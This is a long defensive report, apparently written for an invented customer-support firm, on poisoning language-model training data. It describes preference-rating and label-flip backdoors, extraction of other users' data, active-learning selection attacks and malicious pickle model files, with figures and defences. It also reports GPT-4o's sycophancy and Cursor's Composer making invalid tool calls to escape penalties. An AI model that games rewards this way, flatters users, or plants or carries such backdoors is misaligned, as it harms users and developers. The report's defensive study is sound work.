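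The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but picking at random would score 50% on a two-way choice, so the model ends up with no clear preference. The result for financial news is stronger, although the clean model already accepted a third of the false stories.

The attack mostly failed when the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the news. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 records and up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers. Planted content appeared only when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. The attack worked much better for insecure code in open-ended tasks, perhaps because the model could already write such code and the poisoning only had to make it do so more often. A competitor who wants the firm's assistant to disparage a product may have a similar advantage, since any language model can already write a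 bad review.

The paper also reports much higher figures, 97% for two-way choices and 93% for open questions, from a test of the upper limit of what preference training can teach. In that test, the researchers put the false claims straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. General ability barely changed in that test either, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The attack was weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable, but report only 11% on two-way choices and 5% on open questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, models preferred the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This is possibly because DPO only has to make the preferred answer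 more probable relative to the other one, which it can do without making the preferred answer likely.

As in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, adding clean data gave little protection. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that clean records don't cancel out the poisoned ones because the poisoned records all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions. The researchers used a script to create the attacker's records and never tried the attack on a live product, where a company's filters might have removed some of them.

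### Flipping preference labels

Someone who can edit stored comparisons can take a genuine pair of answers and swap which one the customer preferred, without having to elicit anything. The text stays the same, so a filter that checks only the text can't detect the swap.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what one swap does to DPO. Let $h$ be the difference in $r$ between the two answers, and let $o$ be $+1$ if the first answer won and $-1$ if the second did. The loss for the pair is

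$$-\log \sigma(o\beta h).$$

Its gradient is $-o\beta\,\sigma(-o\beta h)\nabla h$. Swapping the label turns this into $+o\beta\,\sigma(o\beta h)\nabla h$. Because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the difference between the two is simply

$$o\beta\,\nabla h.$$

In a *log-linear* model, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $\nabla h$ never changes during training. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by an amount the attacker can calculate in advance. The attacker then has to find the smallest set of flips whose shifts add up to the desired total. This is hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two algorithms that can solve it under certain conditions. They tested both on data built from a public preference dataset.

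They also prove a minimum. If $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants, an exact attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. The further the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, the more labels the attacker has to change. Large language models aren't log-linear, and for them the effect of a flip generally changes as training proceeds, so an attacker couldn't plan so exactly.

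Yang and colleagues cite earlier theory by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of new pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. That seems to contradict the fixed counts in the experiments. The difference may be that an attacker must outweigh all the clean data to steer a model's whole behaviour, but only the few clean records on the same subject to plant one false claim.

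Ordinary customers can misreport their own comparisons but can't edit anyone else's, so employees and intruders are the main suspects when ratings are flipped. The hash in the origin record should therefore cover the rating as well as the text, or the check for later edits won't detect a flipped rating.

### Extracting other customers' questions

Some contributors may want other customers' data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) studies a contributor who adds records to a training set and later queries the finished model to recover what other people contributed. It reports results for four open models and two datasets of mathematics and coding problems.

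The attacker contributes normal questions with normal answers, along with records in which a user asks for a question on a topic and the response is one of those normal questions. From the second kind of record, the model learns to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data. After training, the attacker asks for questions on hundreds of topics and collects the responses.

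With only the 5,040 honest records, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word. After the attacker added 50 records, it reproduced 8.84%, or roughly 450 questions instead of 120. For Llama-3.1-8B on the second dataset, the rate rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. Some increases were much smaller, such as the smaller Qwen model's rise from 1.19% to 1.28% on the second dataset with 100 poisoned records.

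Those figures come from attacks in which contributors submit both the question and the answer. The firm's case is closer to a second version, in which the attacker writes only the prompts and a hosted model writes the responses. With 100 poisoned records, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 3.49% of the questions in this version, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both parts. The main experiments trained the models on both prompts and answers. Training on the answers alone, as engineers normally do, reduced the leakage, though poisoning still increased leakage in most cases. The firm should keep training on answers alone, because its customers' prompts contain names and order numbers.

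Furukawa and Oprea then tried to filter out 100 poisoned records from among the 5,040 honest ones. They scored each filter by *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that really are poisoned, and *recall* is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

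so it is high only when both are high. The best filter, an anomaly detector that read only the responses, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. At those rates, a filter facing 100 poisoned records would catch about 39 and also discard about 66 honest ones. An attacker who wanted 50 records to get through would have to submit about 82, which is hardly a deterrent.

A language model asked to judge each record's quality and safety did far worse, with an F1 of 0.024. This isn't surprising, since the poisoned records are sensible questions and answers with nothing harmful in them. The researchers also helped the anomaly detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the records, about the true share of poison. A support firm may have one advantage over the builders of a mathematics dataset, because customers rarely ask an assistant to invent customer questions and the firm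 could probably exclude such requests with a simple rule.

### When honest ratings mislead

Ratings can make a model worse even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

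The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The tests before release also looked good. In trials, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user data. The trials partly measured what training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other test results are good.

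*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found something similar in ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably even when the researchers had judged those conversations potentially disempowering. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, a firm that trains on such ratings may reward disempowering behaviour.

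Nie and colleagues report a failure at Meta as well. A reward model scored their twelfth version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. When Meta released that version, one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning, and tries to keep the win rate below 65%. The firm could make the same comparison using a few hundred prompts written by its own staff, which an attacker who controls only customer conversations can't change.

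### Learning within hours or during the conversation

The firm has weeks between capturing a conversation and training on it, but some systems learn much faster. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early warning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that the company shut it down after 16 hours because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets.

A current example is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. The reactions include whether an edit stays in the user's code, which is harder to fake in bulk than a click. But five hours leaves little time to investigate a suspicious group of accounts, and the tests before release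 mainly detect lost ability, so a backdoor wouldn't affect their results.

Composer also shows that discarding records can have side effects. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A firm that trains its models continuously should test whether its ingestion checks create the same kind of loophole.

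The fastest systems update the model during the conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied chat services that adjust a small set of add-on weights after each user message and discard them when the session ends. They sent four open models the same series of increasingly harmful messages, with and without learning. Learning raised the rate at which the models complied with a final harmful request by 13 percentage points on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 15% to 31%. Most of the increase disappeared when the models learned from unrelated or harmless text instead.

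A safety model that screened each message before the update flagged all 100 attacks before the final request. Another detector, which measured changes in how well the updated model predicted a fixed set of harmful answers, caught none of the successful attacks. The updates mainly affected the attacker's target request, so the model's predictions of the fixed set barely changed. The damage in this design is limited to the attacker's own session, but it would extend to other users if a service shared the weights between them.

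Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study defences that limit how far each new batch of data can move a continually trained model. They show that if an attacker can shift the data in a fixed fraction of all batches, in some cases none of these defences can guarantee that training converges on a good model, because the poison looks the same as a real change in what users want. If the attacker poisons only a few batches, the defender can detect the poison by comparing each update with the one before. The theory concerns general damage rather than backdoors, but it suggests that an attacker who adds a little poison to every batch is harder to stop than one who adds it all at once.

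### Limiting records per account

The simplest check is the cap on records per account. The LLM Hypnosis experiments used 200 poisoned records, which would be 1% of the firm's captured conversations. If success depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, matching the 10% share in the experiments would take 2,000 records.

| Records allowed per account | Accounts needed for 200 poisoned records | Accounts needed for 2,000 | Customers needed to fill the 20,000 |
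|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With a cap of 5 records per account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to insert 200 records and 400 accounts to insert 2,000. The firm needs at least 4,000 contributing customers to fill its 20,000-record dataset. A cap of 1 would be safer, but the firm would then need at least 20,000 of them.

How well the cap works depends on how well the firm controls fake accounts. If anyone can register with a new email address, a script can open 400 accounts almost as easily as 40. If the firm accepts records only from paying customers and its cheapest product costs $10, 40 accounts cost $400 and 400 cost $4,000, which a determined competitor could still pay. If the firm can link all 40 accounts through its origin records, it can limit them to 5 records in total. It can't link accounts this way when the attacker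 pays real customers to take part or breaks into their accounts.

The cap also has to apply across training runs. A firm that retrains every week, keeps its old records and allows 5 new ones per account each time would accept 260 records a year from a single account, more than the 200 in the experiment.

Meta's limit of 3% per character is meant to ensure variety, but a firm could similarly limit the number of records about any one product, and fake accounts wouldn't get round that limit. For the invented firm, 3% of the captured conversations would be 600 records, so a cap meant to stop 200 would have to be much lower than 3%. It would also discard honest complaints whenever a product really did go wrong.

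### Checking the conversations themselves

Waiting before using the data gives the firm time to find fraudulent payments, close fake accounts and remove their records. A delay of a month does little harm if the firm retrains a few times a year. It does more harm in a system like Composer, because Jackson and colleagues found that training works best on data from the current version of the model. If no one investigates the accounts while the firm waits, the delay only postpones the poisoning.

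In the LLM Hypnosis attack, the prompt usually contains the answer the attacker wants, so the firm can measure how much of each response already appears in the prompt and set aside the records with a high overlap. This filter would catch the planted sentences about the invented animal. It would probably miss the insecure code, because the prompt has to mention only one short setting and the model writes the rest of the program. It would also flag records from customers who only asked the assistant to correct a letter.

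A stronger test is to remove the part of the prompt that dictates the answer, ask the plain question several times, and check whether the assistant ever gives the logged answer. If it doesn't, the rating applies to an answer the assistant wouldn't have given on its own, and the firm can drop the record. This takes a few extra model calls per suspicious record. The test fails if earlier poisoning has already taught the assistant to give that answer unprompted, so the firm should also run it on an older version of the model.

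Duplicate detection will remove 200 copies of the same prompt, but attackers can vary the wording without making the attack less effective. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of prompts worked as well as a single one on two-way choices, and about 2.5 points better on open-ended tasks. Embeddings can still group prompts by subject, as Meta's do, and 200 conversations about one product from new accounts would form a visible cluster, but so would 200 conversations from real customers after a faulty delivery. The firm should therefore check the accounts behind a cluster before deciding whether to delete it.

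Independent re-rating means that someone else judges the answer without seeing the customer's rating. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, re-rating all 20,000 records would cost at least $20,000, and re-rating a random 500 would cost at least $500. If 200 of the 20,000 are poisoned, a sample of 500 will contain about 5 of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. Staff who know the product can easily spot a false claim about it, but they would pass the records in the extraction attack, because nothing in those records is wrong.

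Having a model re-rate everything costs much less, but it may discard the most useful ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes tests in which a model revised faulty answers with or without the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed more of the faults, yet a judge model tended to prefer the revisions made without it. If the firm deleted every rating that a judge model disagreed with, it would lose some ratings from customers who had noticed something the model couldn't. It would do better to send the disputed ratings to staff, starting with thumbs-up ratings from new accounts.

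## Choosing records to label when attackers can influence the choice

The 5,000 messages that staff label are the invented firm's smallest source, and outsiders control only their wording. The weak point is how the messages are chosen. The firm's current model selects them from a pool of 100,000, and a customer who knows roughly how it chooses can write messages that it is likely to select.

### How the model chooses

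Active learning runs in a loop. After staff label the highest-scoring records, the engineers add them to the training set, retrain the model and use the acquisition function to rescore the rest of the pool. They stop when the labelling budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The most common acquisition functions measure uncertainty. Suppose the model sorts messages into categories and gives category $k$ a probability $p_k$. Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest of these probabilities and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Three standard scores are

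$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

$$\text{margin score} = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}),$$

$$\text{least-confidence score} = 1 - p_{(1)}.$$

A model might classify each of two messages as being about a refund or a delivery, giving probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) for one and (0.95, 0.05) for the other.

| Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Margin score | Least-confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
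| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm.) All three scores put the message with the least certain prediction first, and with only two categories they always rank messages in the same order. With three categories, the rankings can differ. For example, entropy and least confidence rank a message with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) above one with (0.5, 0.5, 0), while margin ranks it below.

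An attacker who wants a record picked therefore has to make the model undecided about it. This also makes the record count for more in training. When the label is $y$, training raises the model's raw score for $y$ in proportion to $1 - p_y$. If "refund" is the right label for both messages, this is 0.5 for the message the model is undecided about and 0.05 for the one it is confident about, so the first raises the score ten times as much.

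An attacker can put a clean-label trigger in such messages, for example by using the same unusual sentence structure in all their refund requests. Labeling the messages correctly doesn't remove the trigger. The model is unsure how to classify the messages from the rest of their wording, so it can reduce its loss by linking the structure to "refund".

### Attacks on small classifiers

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that this kind of attack can work even when labellers make no mistakes, whereas earlier attacks seemed to rely on labelling errors. They trained simple linear classifiers to separate two clouds of artificial points, and to tell handwritten 5s from 6s. The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the classifier's current boundary, and added one record on that boundary each round. Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's record every time.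 Accuracy on the artificial points suffered for about 15 labels and then recovered, while the attack delayed learning on the digits for much longer.

Miller and colleagues then mixed two selection rules. With probability $p$ the learner picked the record expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise it picked the most uncertain one. Raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 steadily improved accuracy under attack and made little difference without one. Choosing entirely at random also resisted the attack, but the classifier learned less well when there was no attacker. The experiments were small, with pools of about 200 records, and some of the attacker's images showed a 5 superimposed on a 6, which a human labeller might well have rejected.

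A more damaging attack targets classifiers built on public models. Engineers with little data often use a public model as a fixed *feature extractor*, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on top. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) assumed an attacker who knows the extractor but not the classifier or the acquisition function. They altered images slightly so that the extractor gave all of them nearly the same features, whatever they showed. Labellers then correctly labelled them "bird", "horse" or "dog", so the classifier received nearly identical inputs with conflicting labels. It couldn't learn from them and stayed uncertain, so the acquisition function kept selecting more of them.

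On one image dataset, the learner began with 20 clean images and chose 500 more to label. It picked all 500 poisoned images, although clean ones outnumbered them eight to one, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%. Much of this loss may have occurred because the learner used all its labels on poisoned images and still had only 20 clean ones. The attack was weaker against a two-layer classifier, which picked 86% of the poisoned images and fell from 84.4% to 70.0% accuracy. Training the extractor along with the classifier cancelled the attack, but that takes more labelled data than a team has at the start.

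In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) also targeted the human labeller. Their poisoned images had to be selected, receive the label the attacker wanted, and plant a backdoor. The attacker couldn't see inside the model but could send it up to about 520,000 images and see either its confidence scores or only its answers. In the version with confidence scores, the attacker also knew the acquisition function. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack success rate exceeded 90% in the best cases, with poison making up less than 0.1% of the training images. On two smaller datasets, the success rate averaged 68% and 48%.

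The researchers also tried their images on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that sends uncertain images to paid workers. Every poisoned image passed the default selection rule. The workers gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted, and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. SageMaker also trained on the model's own labels for images it was confident about, so an attacker might aim for high confidence instead and avoid the human labellers.

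*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the selection step helps a backdoor. Its attack, ALA, assumes far more access, since the attacker has a full copy of the current model. The attacker picks images of one class that are already difficult for the model, adds a faint pattern as the trigger, and adjusts each image until the model is as uncertain as possible about it. The labels stay correct. The following results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned.

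| Acquisition function | Poison selected before adjustment | Poison selected after adjustment | Attack success rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The attack tuned its images for entropy, which may be why margin sampling picked far fewer of them. When the researchers forced the learner to take every poisoned image in the first round, the success rate was 46.0%, about the same as when the learner selected images by entropy or least confidence.

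Zhi and colleagues also report success rates of up to 94% on photographs of house numbers with 1% poison, but random selection already gave between 74.5% and 84.4% there. An attack can fail even when its images are selected. With another kind of trigger on the same photographs, entropy selection picked every poisoned image, but the attack succeeded only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten digits. ALA lost its advantage when the attacker tuned the images on a different model from the one doing the selecting. Models are often uncertain about different images, even when they are equally accurate.

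*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) found that poisoning the most uncertain images worked worst. On CIFAR-10 with a deep network, the success rate was below about 10% for images the model was uncertain about and about 90% for images it was confident about. The apparent conflict with the findings above probably comes from the experiment's setup, in which the attacker added the trigger after selection and also changed the label. The attack therefore didn't depend on getting images selected, and a false label produces the largest error to learn from when the model is confident about the image. With correct labels, uncertain images produce the larger error.

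Mendez also compared poisoning before and after selection. The firm's customers can only poison data before selection, and this gave lower and less stable success rates than poisoning afterwards because the learner didn't pick every poisoned image. In most experiments, success rates rose fastest in the first five to ten rounds, so the firm should check its early batches most carefully.

These experiments mostly used small image classifiers, and an attacker can't add faint noise to a sentence. But a customer can write a message that is half about a refund and half about a delivery without access to a model. However, staff may be undecided about the label too, and then the attacker no longer controls it.

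### Automatic selection for language models

Developers of language models also use software to choose the best few thousand records from a larger set, often without human labelling. Researchers have published few attacks on this step. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), earlier studies mostly assumed that poisoned records go straight into training. Some treated selection as a possible defence but did not check whether poison survives it in a realistic pipeline.

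The most direct test is *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which considers a data supplier who writes records to score well with three kinds of selector. LESS estimates how much a record would influence the results the developer cares about, IFD favours records that are difficult for the model, and DEITA rates quality. The supplier can't alter the selector or see which records it chose, but can generate many versions of a record and submit the most promising. Training on the submitted version must still produce the behaviour the supplier wants, which limits how far the supplier can tailor it to score well. The developer has an advantage too, because the list of selected records shows, before training starts, what share came from each supplier.

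Selectors based on influence may be especially easy to exploit. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes an attack that exploits the tendency of many influence measures to rate outliers as more important. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), a seller could inflate the measured value of data by changing only that data, without knowing the exact formula used to value it. Both papers are about sellers who want more money, but a supplier could use the same methods to get a poisoned record selected.

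Quality scores don't reliably separate poison from good text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a classifier that developers use to filter web pages for pretraining. It passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, the campaign that feeds buggy code to AI companies' crawlers, and only 11.2% of real English pages. The comparison exaggerates the poison's quality because raw web pages include a lot of junk. Still, a developer who applied this filter to a mixture of the two would raise the ratio of poison to ordinary pages almost fourfold. Poisoned text from three published attacks survived filtering about as often as its clean counterpart, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points.

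Graf and colleagues found much the same with web comments. About 7.2% of natural comments passed the filters, and replacing them with planted ones made no significant difference. In at least one counterexample, *Winter Soldier* (2025), a quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts. A quality filter is therefore worth running against careless attackers, but gives little protection against those who write well.

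### How selection multiplies the poison

Suppose an attacker puts 500 messages into the firm's pool of 100,000, or 0.5% of it. If the firm chose 5,000 messages at random, it would expect to pick

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{500}{100{,}000} = 25$$

of them. If the acquisition function ranks all 500 near the top, the firm picks all 500, and they make up 10% of the labelled messages. The poison's share has risen from 0.5% to 10%, a twentyfold *enrichment*.

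Selection cannot raise the attacker's share of the labelled messages more than twentyfold here, because the pool is twenty times the number of labels. If the firm labelled only 1,000 messages, the limit would be a hundredfold. Active learning saves the most money when a firm labels a small part of a large pool, which is also when an attacker can gain the most from it.

Choosing half the messages at random still leaves 2,500 places for uncertain messages, more than enough for all 500 poisoned ones. In the next table, the attacker has 50 accounts, as in the firm's threat model, and sends 10 messages from each.

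| How the firm chooses 5,000 messages (invented example) | Poisoned messages chosen, at worst | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 25 (expected) | 1 |
| All by uncertainty | 500 | 20 |
| Half by uncertainty, half at random | 500 | 20 |
| 250 by uncertainty, 4,750 at random | About 262 | About 10 |
| All by uncertainty, at most 2 per account | 100 | 4 |
| All by uncertainty, at most 1 per account | 50 | 2 |

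Random picks reduce the number of poisoned messages labelled only when they leave too few places for the uncertain messages. Mixing worked for Miller and colleagues because their attacker added one record per round and the learner labelled one per round, so every pick made by another rule kept out a poisoned record. The firm has ten times as many places as the attacker has messages, so it could give some places to random picks and still have room for every poisoned message.

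Random selection also needs more labels to reach the same accuracy. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) compared it with a method that picks varied images. That method needed 572 labels on average to reach 89% accuracy at telling aeroplanes from frogs, while random selection needed 1,186. If the same ratio held for the firm, a random label would be worth about half a chosen one, and choosing half the messages at random would waste about a quarter of the labelling budget. This estimate is rough, because the method also trained on computer-generated images, which account for some of the saving.

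A cap on the number of records chosen from each account limits an attacker whatever the records' scores are. The firm is still at risk, because 50 to 100 well-made records may be enough for a simple backdoor, and an attacker with 500 accounts would get round the cap.

### Checks on the selected batch

The easiest check, which needs no labels, is to compare the sources of the selected messages with those of the whole pool. If accounts opened in the last month wrote 2% of the pool but 15% of the batch, someone should look at those accounts before staff label anything. Honest groups can also stand out, such as customers writing in a second language, whose messages may be harder for the model, so the firm should also compare each batch with earlier batches selected in the same way. If an attacker sends only one message from each account, no single account will stand out, so the comparison has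 to use features the accounts share, such as sign-up date or payment details.

A cap makes labeling slightly less efficient, because the firm has to replace a few high-scoring messages with lower-scoring ones. The loss should be small when one customer's messages resemble each other, since the model learns little from the tenth complaint about the same parcel. But with a cap of 1, the firm needs 5,000 different customers to fill the batch.

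Clusters of near-identical features are the clearest sign of the attack by Müller and Böttinger, whose poisoned images collapsed to a single point while clean ones spread widely. The firm can compute embeddings for the selected messages and look for tight groups, especially groups whose members have different labels. A second embedding model makes the test stronger. Messages crafted to look the same to one public model will probably look different to another, whereas real duplicates will look the same to both. The check would probably miss ALA, because each of its images starts from a different original. (Detectors that search a whole dataset for unusual features belong to the later screening stage.)

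The firm can also limit how many messages it takes from each cluster. Lin and colleagues group the pool into clusters and choose the records in each that are furthest from anything already labelled. This may add no expense, since staff no longer label the same thing repeatedly. Mendez mentions a related method that favours records from well-populated parts of the pool, to avoid isolated, artificial ones. It improved robustness by up to 24.4% in one test, but 500 similar messages could create a well-populated area of their own.

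General anomaly filters are poorly suited to active learning, which selects unfamiliar records because the model learns most from them. A filter that removes everything unusual also removes these useful records.

The firm could draw 500 of its 5,000 messages at random before the model chooses the rest, then compare the selected messages with this control batch. If the attacker's 500 messages all score highly, their shared sentence structure will appear in about 11% of the selected messages and about 0.5% of the control batch. At the exchange rate from Lin and colleagues, the firm loses about 260 labels' worth of learning by drawing the control batch at random, or 5% of the budget. The comparison shows the engineers which patterns to investigate, although some differences will have innocent causes and the control batch won't stop any poison from entering.

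Labelled records that outsiders can't see or influence have another use. Lin and colleagues keep a secret test set and measure accuracy on it after each round. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, three other people relabel the newest records, and the team discards any on which they disagree. People labelled CIFAR-10 images correctly 93.91% of the time in earlier research, so if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three is right is

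$$1 - (1 - 0.9391)^3 \approx 99.98\%.$$

Having three people relabel a suspect batch of 500 messages would take 1,500 extra labels, which is practical only if it happens rarely. Relabelling protects against a dishonest labeller and general damage, but not against ALA, because ALA left accuracy unchanged and three honest people would confirm its labels.

Labellers can notice things that the acquisition function can't detect, if someone tells them what to report. In the SageMaker test, nobody had warned the workers about tampering, but they could answer "unsure". For one class of images, they gave that answer for 8.6% of the labels on poisoned images and none of the labels on clean ones. The firm could add a button for reporting messages that seem oddly worded, copied from a template or written to fit two categories. If reporting adds five seconds to each message, labelling 5,000 messages will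 take about seven extra hours.

Enrichment helps the labellers spot the attack. They would see one poisoned message in 200 in a random sample, but one in ten if the attack works as planned. An employee who reads similar messages one after another has a good chance of noticing that they share an odd structure, so the firm should sort each batch by similarity before handing it out.

The firm can also make its selection harder to predict. ALA needs the exact model, so the firm could score the pool with a private model that customers never use, and change acquisition functions between rounds. It should also not show confidence scores in its product, and should limit how many queries one account can send. Scoring with a different model wastes some labels, because staff will label messages that confuse the private model but not the assistant. Secrecy also doesn't stop Müller and Böttinger's attacker,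 who only needs to know which public feature extractor the firm uses.

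## Checking datasets and models downloaded from public hubs

The invented firm downloads 10,000 support records from a hub. It also starts from a model that someone else pretrained, and it may download a teacher model or add-on weights. Opening a downloaded file can run hidden code on the firm's computer. Someone may also have changed the file's content after the publisher released it, or the file may have contained poison when it was first published. Most checks help against only one or two of these three dangers.

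| Check | Code that runs on opening | Content changed after publication | Poison present from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Finds many cases | No help | No help |
| Plain-text or weights-only format | Removes most of the risk | No help | No help |
| Trial run on an isolated computer | Finds code that acts during the trial | No help | Little help |
| Hash, signature or pinned version | No help if the code was there from the start | Detects or prevents it | No help |
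| Reading and screening the records | No help | Finds some cases | Finds some cases |

### Files that run code when opened

Many models come as *pickle* files, a format the programming language Python uses to save objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some instructions import a function from a software library, and others call that function with values stored in the file. In a legitimate file, the function might rebuild a table of weights. An attacker can instead choose a function that runs commands as soon as someone loads the file.

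Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an ordinary antivirus program, which doesn't cover pickle attacks. A second scan lists the functions that a pickle imports, without running them, and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". A file with no warning may not have been scanned yet (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Scans also raise false alarms, since code inside model weights is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

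Scanners mostly compare the imported functions with a list of forbidden ones, a list of permitted ones, or both. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that neither kind of list can be complete. Python's libraries contain too many functions for anyone to list every dangerous one, and a list of permitted functions flags harmless models that use a function not on it. They found 22 routes by which five common libraries load pickle data, and all four scanners they tested missed malicious files on 19 of them. They also identified 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. They reported the gaps to the vendors, who have probably fixed some of them since.

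A list of permitted functions is more practical for a firm that loads only a few kinds of model. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a free tool that enforces such a list with one line of code. But strict lists can also stop harmless models from loading. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) cites a similar tool that blocked every malicious file in its tests but failed to load 20% of the harmless models.

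Ali and Case's tool instead runs each model in a separate process and monitors its requests to the operating system, such as to open a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of these gave an attacker remote access to the victim's computer, and it had been on the hub for three days and downloaded 108 times before they detected it. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. These percentages may be too high, because the 41 exclude any malicious models that the new tool missed. The tool can't detect code that stays inactive during the trial run, so Ali and Case recommend it alongside ordinary scanning. Half of the trial runs took 12.3 seconds or less, so the firm could easily do one for every model it downloads. A trial run wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the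 weights, because a backdoored model makes the same requests to the operating system as a clean one.

The firm can avoid most of the problem by choosing formats that cannot contain code. The safetensors format stores only weights, and PyTorch, a widely used library, has a weights-only setting that restricts what a pickle can load to arrays of numbers and other simple values. The user must then get the code that defines the model elsewhere. Formats that are advertised as safe but store the complete model deserve less trust. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown flaws in mechanisms such as a setting called "safe mode", and each flaw let an attacker run code. In their survey, practitioners tended to trust settings with reassuring names.

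Warnings on a hub don't stop people from using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. Other developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones. These totals somewhat exaggerate the danger, because the most frequently used model was a test file from Hugging Face. But the researchers also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model using one of five common libraries. In 553 of them, the safeguard that would have blocked the flagged problem was missing or switched off.

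Datasets are easier to handle than models, because text doesn't need a format that can run code. Some datasets come with a loading script, which can be malicious, but the firm can ignore it and read the text file with its own code.

### A look-alike at the top of the trending list

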